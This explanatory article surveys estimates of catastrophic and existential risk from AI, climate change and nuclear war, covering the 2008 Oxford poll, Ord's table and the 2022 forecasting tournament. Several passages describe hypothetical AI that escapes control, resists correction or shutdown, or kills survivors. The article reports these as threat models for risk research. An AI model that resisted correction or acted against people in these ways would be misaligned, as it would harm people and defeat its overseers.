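# Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, climate change and war, and the case for optimism about human development

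## What the estimates measure

Estimates of catastrophic risk are probabilities that people assign to events that would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, forecasters, climate scientists and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) have produced many of these estimates, often for the period up to 2100. They cover threats including AI, climate change and war, especially nuclear war. They also bear on whether human development (longer lives, higher incomes, more schooling) will continue through the century, because a large enough disaster would break even a long-running trend.

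The threats work in different ways. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, describes three ways AI could cause global disaster. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it might help escalate a military crisis. AI might also advance sciences such as bioengineering faster than anyone can govern them. Finally, developers might lose control of an artificial general intelligence, a system that plans better than people and could pursue its goals without regard for human survival. Warming kills through heat, drought, flood, famine and disease. Nuclear war kills through blasts and fires, and might kill far more people through nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause.

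There are no past human extinctions to count, so any estimate of the probability of extinction is mostly a judgement. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gives the example of the first atomic test, which some people at the time feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew then, the disaster had some probability. An estimate in this sense depends on what people know as well as on the state of the world, so it can change when only their knowledge does.

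### The outcomes

The simplest outcome to define is a number of deaths, but the thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that a disaster should count as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that puts the threshold at 10% of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million deaths, eighty times the lower figure. The 1918 influenza pandemic falls between the two, with a death toll of 17 million to 100 million people, or 1–5% of humanity.

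In recent forecasting, "catastrophe" usually means an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive, the threshold that a large forecasting tournament adopted in 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a threshold of about 10% of humanity, but it counts people affected, so mass unemployment or the failure of democratic institutions could qualify without any deaths. Health researchers sometimes count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead, the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death.

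Collapse of civilisation means the breakdown of the systems that keep large societies going, with no agreed death toll. In one pandemic scenario in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, food, water, power and law enforcement all fail. A collapse might be regional or worldwide, and might last a decade or be permanent.

Extinction, the death of all humans, is a much more demanding outcome than any of these. Whatever caused it would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. An analysis in Scientific American gives a sense of the distance: a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. (The 2022 tournament accordingly treated a population of less than 5,000 as extinction.)

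Existential catastrophe is the broadest idea and the hardest to apply. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and calls a risk "existential" only if it is both global and terminal. His definition covers any risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*), and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy that potential. Ord's wording mentions only humanity, but he explains that he does not mean to exclude animals or any successors to *Homo sapiens*. In practice the two definitions cover much the same events. *The precipice* (Ord,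 2020) divides those events into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

Both definitions therefore include futures in which people survive. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition based on extinction alone would miss cases that analysts worry about just as much. But according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writers more often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. If a figure for "existential risk" comes without a definition, it could refer to extinction alone or to the broader category.

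Each of the three threats can rank high on one of these outcomes and low on another.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a simulation of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which more than two billion people could die, mostly of hunger, though another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder result. Two billion deaths would be well over twice the threshold for a catastrophe. Bostrom nevertheless says that such a war is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He says the same of a world war fought with conventional weapons. He treats an all-out war between the United States and Russia differently, because nobody can be sure that humanity would recover from it.

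Whether climate change counts as an existential risk depends largely on whether the damage is permanent. The philosopher Peter Singer (2024), in *Will we survive the next 100 years?*, imagines runaway warming that makes most of the planet too hot to live in, while Antarctica and the far north become habitable. The loss might last for millennia, but eventually the planet would cool and the survivors' descendants would spread out again. If that is the worst case, Singer concludes, climate change is a disaster but not an existential risk. But Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe include a change of climate that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, even if it doesn't shorten humanity's survival. The two views don't really conflict, because they describe warming with different long-term outcomes, which a death toll alone would not distinguish.

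AI can produce the reverse of the India–Pakistan case, an existential catastrophe that need not kill many people. Advanced technology might let one oppressive regime control the whole world permanently, or AI systems might permanently deprive people of any say over their future. Either outcome would be an "unrecoverable dystopia" in Ord's sense, even though it might add little to a count of deaths and would not count as extinction.

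So there is no single ranking of the three risks. Bostrom attempted one in 2002, for extinction alone, and offered it as a basis for discussion. He placed nuclear holocaust second among the possible causes, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway warming eleventh. A ranking by expected deaths over the next thirty years could be quite different and still be consistent with his reasoning.

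Another reason forecasters tend to ask about deaths is that a forecasting question needs an answer somebody can check. Greaves points out that an observer writing just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent, and so could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened. But questions about deaths leave out the bloodless outcomes that make up part of the worry about AI.

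People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors. Singer notes that if only the number of deaths matters, killing nearly everyone is almost as bad as killing everyone. Many philosophers in this field think extinction would be much worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Greaves adds that early extinction might not be bad at all on some ethical views, such as those that give strong priority to reducing suffering.

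### From one year to a century

Estimates that rest on past events often come as an annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To get from there to a probability by 2100, it is easiest to start with the chance that nothing happens. If the hazard is *h*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *h*)^*n*. Whatever remains is the probability that the event happens at some point:

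P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Over the 75 years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2100, a hazard of 0.1% a year gives a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.999^75, or 7.2%, and a hazard of 1% a year gives 1 − 0.99^75, or 52.9%. Multiplying the hazard by the number of years gives a fair approximation for the smaller hazard (7.5%) but a poor one for the larger (75%). The 1% hazard amounts to less than 5% over a five-year term of government, which may be part of why it is easy to tolerate.

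ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, that comes to less than about 1 in 11,600 over 75 years. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that modern societies do, so the same natural shock might do more damage now. The survival record is also weaker evidence about human-made threats, because it includes only some eighty years with nuclear weapons and none with an artificial general intelligence.

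In this form, the formula holds only if the risk stays the same every year. If it changes, one has to multiply together each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe. A risk of 1% a year that lasts ten years and then vanishes gives a total of 9.6%, as does a steady risk of about 0.13% a year for all 75 years. The two call for very different responses, but a single figure for 2100 does not distinguish them. A steady rate is a reasonable first assumption for some kinds of war but a doubtful one for AI, because the systems change from year to year.

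### Medians and means

When many people answer the same question, whoever reports the result has to reduce the answers to one number. If five forecasters put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 50%, the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) is 1%, and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 10.7%. If the highest estimate were 5% instead of 50%, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would fall to 1.7%.

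Answers about rare disasters usually have this lopsided shape because they can't go below zero but can go far above it. The mean therefore tends to be higher than the median, sometimes by a lot, and a headline can sound alarming or reassuring depending on which one its writer picked. Both are valid summaries. The median shows what the middle person thinks. The mean makes more sense for somebody who considers all five equally likely to be right and wants to calculate expected deaths, since the 50% should count in that calculation. But no single number would show that four of the five roughly agree and one does not.

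### One event under two causes

Adding up separate estimates for AI, climate and war does not reliably give the total risk. If an AI system set off a nuclear war, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI, another under nuclear war, and a third, asked about both risks, could correctly count them under both. If the third forecaster gives 5% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for a nuclear one, and 2 percentage points of each come from this kind of war, the two estimates add up to 8%, but the chance of at least one of the catastrophes is 6%, because the shared 2 points should be counted only once.

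Separate estimates for each threat can also miss risks that arise from a combination of threats. Drought, for example, might worsen a conflict between two nuclear powers. A climate estimate that counts only deaths from heat and failed harvests would omit the deaths from that war. An estimate based on the rate of past wars might omit them too, because those wars broke out in a cooler climate. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards such combinations as a large part of the problem, because warming may aggravate other threats, and a nuclear war, though unlikely to cause extinction directly, would badly weaken the world's ability to cope with anything else. AI risks are especially hard to separate from others. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fitted no single category.

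### Four questions

Before comparing one estimate with another, it is worth asking of each: which outcome, by when, from what cause, and judged by whom?

A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie list a dozen of these estimates, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen and less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun up to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates are hard to compare because, as Grey and Segerie warn, many of the people on the list give no date, and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control. A nuclear war that AI helped to start also may or may not count. Some of the spread is surely real disagreement, but we can't tell from the list how much.

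The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a study that comes closer to isolating the last question. The study's 22 participants discussed a single outcome, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all specialists in the subject, put the probability at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in the 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

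## Early estimates: a conference poll in 2008 and Toby Ord's table of 2020

In July 2008, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. They gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight threats would cause at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, or human extinction. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median of 19% for that overall risk. Among the individual threats, the highest median for extinction was 5%, given both to superintelligent AI and to weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules). The median was 4% for all wars together and 1% for nuclear wars.

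The answers for AI and for nuclear war had different shapes. For nuclear wars, the median fell from 30% for a million deaths to 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction. For AI it went from 10% to 5% and then stayed at 5%. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war on that scale would usually leave survivors. (This is only a rough reading, because the medians come from separate questions.)

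The poll is weak evidence. Those who answered were mainly academics who already worked on catastrophic risks, and people who travel to a conference on the subject probably worry about it more than most of their colleagues do. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many replied, so the 19% could be the median of a hundred answers or a dozen. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if, as may have happened, some people left a blank to mean zero. They also warn of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a higher total for a risk that has been split into parts, and they advise readers to treat the results with caution.

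Taking a median doesn't fix these problems. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that pooling many guesses cancels out errors only if people judge independently, which is hard to ensure when they fill in a survey at the same conference.

Climate change was not among the eight threats. Several respondents wrote in "climate-induced disasters", but the poll produced no figure for that risk.

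### Ord's table

Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from climate change and most other threats that people in the field discuss. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. In Ord's table, "unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Aird (2020) recorded the figures in a public database of published estimates, which also contains the poll's medians for extinction.

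| Threat | Poll: a billion dead by 2100 | Poll: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or unaligned AI | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | no figure |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | not asked | not asked | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Natural pandemics | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
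| All causes | not asked | 19% | 1 in 6 |

Converted to a full century, the poll's 19% becomes about 20%, close to Ord's 17%. This similarity may be only weak confirmation. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the people who made them had probably read each other's figures or talked at length. Ord was a colleague of Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Despite the similar totals, Ord's figure for nuclear war is a tenth of the poll's, even though it covers more outcomes.

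Ord gave some of his reasons for the low figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He knew of no scientifically established way for even an all-out war with the nuclear arsenals of the time to cause extinction, and of no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. He saw much of the climate risk in extreme warming. When he wrote the book, climate scientists gave about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. The climate figure is low because it combines a small chance of extreme warming with a small chance that people could never recover from it.

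Ord thought AI could lead directly to permanent disaster. The leading systems of the late 2010s learned to win games against opponents who were trying to stop them, and nobody knew how to teach such a system human values. If a much more capable system of this kind pursued the wrong goal, it would try to defeat people's attempts to correct it. An AI could also counter survivors' efforts to recover, which warming and fallout cannot do, so humanity might lose control of its future for good. This difference explains why Ord ranks AI first. His figure of 1 in 10 is a separate judgement about how likely such a system is and how likely people are to keep control of it.

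Ord tells readers not to treat the figures as precise, because their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". He usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Taken literally, that means 1 in 1,000 could stand for anything from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000, and 1 in 10 for anything from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 30. The risk from AI, listed as 100 times the risk from nuclear war, could then be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times as large. If the other estimates stayed the same, the total risk would range from about 1 in 10 at the low end of the AI range to more than 1 in 3 at the high end.

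Climate change may also add risk indirectly, beyond the direct risk in the table. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord guessed that removing climate change from the next century would lower total existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, partly because international tension would fall. The upper end is ten times his estimate of the direct risk.

Other people's estimates vary much more widely than Ord's rounding would allow. For AI, Aird lists an estimate of 50% from the researcher Buck Shlegeris and one of 0.05% from James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*. Fodor covered only one route to disaster and said nobody should take his numbers very seriously, since he gave them mostly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated a related quantity at about 10%, which is close to Ord's figure, but called his estimate "kind of a random number".

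### What changed by 2024

In the talk, Ord said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen and the picture for AI was mixed. He gave no new probabilities, because none of the risks had changed enough to alter his heavily rounded figures.

The climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the four standard paths that climate scientists had used, and were heading between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people's efforts to cut emissions made the world safer, whereas the narrower range only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

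In an online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter objected that the IPCC now also expects some kinds of serious harm at lower temperatures than before, in some cases by roughly a degree. Someone replied that this did look like a serious change for the worse. The commenter still expected the lower forecasts of warming to outweigh it but had not done the calculation. The climate update is therefore probably right in direction, but its size is less certain.

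For nuclear risk, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the expected expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had stopped funding it. He thought stockpiles would most likely start to grow, perhaps by a lot. This matters because his original estimate was low partly because of the size of the arsenals at the time.

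The news on AI was mixed. Language models, which do not inherently pursue goals, had replaced game-playing systems at the front of the field. They had also been trained on so much human writing that Ord thought the problem was now "making them care" about ethics rather than giving them enough information about it. He expected people to build agents (systems that act towards goals) out of language models, and developers have since done so on a large scale, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring. He also feared that a race between the world's largest companies would push laboratories to release systems too early. Meanwhile, governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

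### How good the methods are

Beard and colleagues evaluated the methods people use to arrive at such numbers. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, sorted the methods into ten types and rated each type, from "very low" to "high", on four criteria: rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to decision-makers. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

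Ord's table fits most naturally into the category of individual opinion, which scored low to medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty. Simple surveys, such as the 2008 poll, did slightly better, with medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Opinions are easy to obtain and can be persuasive when they come from someone famous. But experts rarely train themselves to judge how uncertain they should be, even though a few hours of practice would help most people.

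Estimates from models can also be unreliable. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza. One team's estimate was more than ten million times the other's. Extrapolating from the past is also difficult, because a disaster that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it.

Beard and colleagues would like more structured questioning of experts. In the Delphi technique, for example, a panel gives estimates, reads an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revises. They also describe how the researcher David Manheim questioned specialists in infectious disease who at first disputed that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would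 need. Most of them reached reasonable agreement on an estimate. A determined interviewer can also use this method to talk people into a number, but others can at least inspect the reasons.

Two later projects applied parts of this advice to AI. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave much lower figures than Ord's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's calculation splits the risk into a chain of steps.

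Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He stresses that an existential catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some threshold, so an estimate needs both the chance of the event and the chance that it turns out that badly. Separating the two lets a critic say which one looks wrong. For example, if the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century were 10%, Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 would mean that one such war in a hundred permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

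Baum also noticed from the ratings that the methods that give the best results are the hardest to use. He questions how often anyone needs a numerical estimate, since an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and the people in charge often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. These points are fair, but few measures against AI or nuclear war have no downside, and choosing between them requires at least a rough idea of how large each risk is. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accept that good methods tend to be hard to use, but reply that the field could still easily improve on both counts because so many estimates apply even the simple methods badly.

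### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the leading estimates are substantially too high, and Ord's figure for climate change was one of the first he criticized. A report by the researcher John Halstead, which 19 experts checked, gives him some support on that figure. According to the *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead puts the chance that warming kills everyone very near zero. He also considers the wider existential risk, which Ord was estimating, negligible.

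A separate argument of Thorstad's grants the high estimates and asks what follows from them. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extends a model that Ord himself helped to develop, and finds that high risk tends to weaken the case for spending on prevention. The simplest version assumes the same risk *r* in every century. If humanity gets through the present century, it can then expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by an amount *d* therefore gains, on average,

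*d* × 1/*r* centuries.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains six years if the risk is 1 in 6, and a century if it is 1 in 100. Surviving one danger helps less when the world is more dangerous in general, because another will probably follow soon.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting errors of this sort pushes the value of prevention well below the leading estimates. This shows that a high probability of catastrophe does not by itself make prevention overwhelmingly important, at least for somebody who cares mainly about the very long future, although people who expect to be alive this century have a more immediate reason to care. It does not show that the probability of 1 in 6 is wrong.

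The argument also depends on the risk staying high. If it is high now and much lower later (the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title), the survivors inherit a long future and prevention becomes valuable again. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, gives a reason to think that AI could fit this pattern. The arrival of superintelligent AI, unlike the danger from asteroids, doesn't recur every century. If such a system is possible, people will build one and either survive the transition or not. A benign superintelligence might then remove the other risks as well. But this fully answers the argument only if those risks stay low permanently, and a probability for the next hundred years, such as Ord's, is no evidence about whether they will.

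## The forecasting tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to persuade each other. This design avoided several of the faults that Beard and colleagues had found in earlier estimates. Everyone used the same definitions and dates, had to give written reasons, and could earn money for good ones.

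The superforecasters had built their track records mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics. To find experts, the organisers advertised and approached university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They chose 32 specialists in AI, nine in climate, and others in nuclear weapons, disease or general long-run risks. Williams warns in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the specialists in biological risk do not represent their field, because the organisers were partly looking for people interested in existential risk. The same is probably true of the other experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

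Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, discussed the questions and wrote a shared page on each one that gave the strongest argument for the team's median forecast and plausible arguments for higher and lower figures. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only after this, and could then revise their forecasts one last time.

### How to reward a forecast about 2100

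Most forecasting tournaments pay people according to how well their probabilities match what happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones. Someone who made a forecast in 2022 about 2100 would wait 78 years to be paid, and someone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive the money.

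The organisers could score questions about 2024 and 2030 by comparing the forecasts with what happened, and they gave prizes for well-argued reasons. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Participants scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers. If the experts' median for some disaster was 3%, a person who had predicted 2% would do better than one who had predicted 20%, whatever either of them believed about the disaster.

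Reciprocal scoring is meant to make forecasters study the same evidence and arguments as the careful people whose conclusions they are predicting, but knowing those people also helps. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may not mean that they understood the risks better.

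The best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts, but 0.24% among their best-scoring fifth. Among the superforecasters it was 0.38%, and 0.088% among their best-scoring fifth. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar mentions evidence that good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds for 2100. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

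Reciprocal scoring is also limited because it rewards participants for predicting other people's answers, so it still relies on them to report their own probabilities honestly. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the incentives probably didn't spoil the results. He argues that participants had little to gain from misreporting their beliefs when the probabilities were so low, and that at some point one has to trust people with good records to say what they think.

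### What the two groups expected

An event had to pass the 10% threshold within five years to count as a catastrophe in the tournament. In the rows below for single threats, "experts" means specialists in that threat.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
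| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | second to AI | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, almost twice as likely as AI, while the experts ranked AI first. Both groups ranked AI first for extinction. Alexander suggests a reason similar to Ord's: people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, but an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

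The two groups also agree on how the risk of extinction from AI compares with the risk from nuclear war. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war, and the experts' ratio is almost the same (3% to 0.55%), although their figures are seven or eight times higher. Ord's ratio was 100. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters and Ord agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural disasters, but this clearly overstates their agreement on AI and nuclear war. The superforecasters rated both risks lower than Ord did, and the difference was far larger for AI.

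The superforecasters' median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe was 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, roughly what a constant risk of 0.05–0.06% a year would produce. For an AI catastrophe, their medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. They therefore saw almost no danger from AI before 2030, then a risk of perhaps 0.03–0.04% a year, a little over half the nuclear rate. The AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so they too expected most of the danger after 2030.

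Comparisons down the expert columns need care because different specialists answered for each risk. About 30 AI specialists answered on AI, while only seven biorisk specialists completed the final survey on pathogens, down from 14 at the start. If people who fear a danger are more likely to study it, differences between the rows partly reflect how worried each profession is. The superforecasters' columns don't have this problem, as nearly the same people answered every question. However, Williams reports that the experts pooled into a single group still rate pathogens below both AI and nuclear war.

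The pathogen figures also come from a weaker procedure. Participants answered these questions only in surveys at the beginning and end, without written reasons or debate, because the tournament's funders worried that detailed discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. The main tournament did ask about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Several teams started from a historical rate of around 0.3% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. Superforecasters lowered this to about 4% for a natural pathogen and biorisk experts to about 8%, mainly because of modern medicine. The groups therefore differed by a factor of two on a question with a long historical record, compared with a factor of 100 on extinction from engineered pathogens, which has no record.

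The superforecasters' separate figures for extinction, including those for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, add up to just under 0.5%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and the 1% also covers causes that had no question of their own, so the table is not a complete breakdown of the risk.

### No estimate for climate change

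The tournament has no figure for deaths from climate change because the organisers did not ask how likely it was to kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it. According to Williams, the human-caused threats they asked about were AI, nuclear war and biological risk. Their climate questions covered the global temperature, the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. According to Alexander, both groups broadly agreed about how much the planet would warm. The tournament is the best-known comparison of these threats, and the Lancet Commission reused its figures in 2026.

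This gap does not mean that forecasters ranked man-made climate change low. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had expected it to come first and asked where it would rank, assuming that the "non-anthropogenic" category meant natural changes of climate. The category is broader, covering disasters that people do not cause, such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, but it excludes man-made warming. Superforecasters gave the category a 0.05% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2100.

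The figures for catastrophe from any cause, 9% and 20%, should include deaths from climate change, but its share can't be separated out. Even a direct question about climate change might have produced a low number because of the five-year limit. Warming that killed a billion people over several decades might never have met the definition. Alexander makes a similar point about the Black Death, which killed about 20% of the world's population by his figures but took too long to qualify.

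The forecast closest to a climate estimate was about food. Williams reports that both groups gave a chance of around 6% that worldwide production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years at some point by 2100. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, though some forecasters also mentioned climate change, AI and biological disasters, and they disagreed about how much warming would affect harvests. The 6% is higher than the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe. They may have expected other causes to account for the difference, or they may not have compared the two answers. Either way, the 6% does not show how much of the risk is due to warming.

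### Why the debate changed so few minds

The tournament paid people to persuade each other, but the gap hardly narrowed, partly for practical reasons. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants recall exchanging views through written comments, often with people they knew only as usernames. One usually waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another would have liked calls to find out where a disagreement came from. A reader of the full report adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views, although nobody seems to have tested this.

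Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the tournament's 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. In an account that Alexander quotes, he says he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities. He noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning in the part of the tournament he saw. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He made some headway with one person who doubted that an AI could understand cause and effect, by pointing them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, but that person probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

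If this had been the whole disagreement, it would have largely disappeared once the sceptics assumed that powerful AI was coming. A survey after the tournament allows a rough test. The organisers asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, and defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as deeply. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median rose from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI to 1% under this assumption. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. So doubts about whether AGI would come explain some of the gap, but most of it concerns what would happen next. (The comparison isn't exact, since the later question asked about extinction without naming AI as its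 cause.)

According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' reasons, the sceptics in that second disagreement stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that 5,000 survivors would be enough to avoid extinction, and that two million people live in the Sahara and some ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another team argued that even an AI trying to prevent people from switching it off would have little reason to search every jungle village. The worried side replied that such an AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or kill people without intending to, for instance by reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

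The sceptics' argument is strong if an AI would have to kill people one community at a time, but much weaker if it could make the planet uninhabitable. Which scenario applies depends on how capable the AI would be, and no one can settle that from past cases.

Participants' general outlook may also have mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and disease. The technical arguments about these dangers have little in common, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilisation is, or how far to trust arguments for dangers that have no precedent. Debate about AI alone would do little to resolve that. The institute later brought people sceptical of AI risk and specialists worried about it together again to look for nearer-term events that would change their minds.

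News about AI made little difference either, at least at first. According to Alexander, the institute questioned a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their earlier answers.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The total of 172 is higher than McCluskey's 59, probably because one topic could be asked about for several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both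 did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

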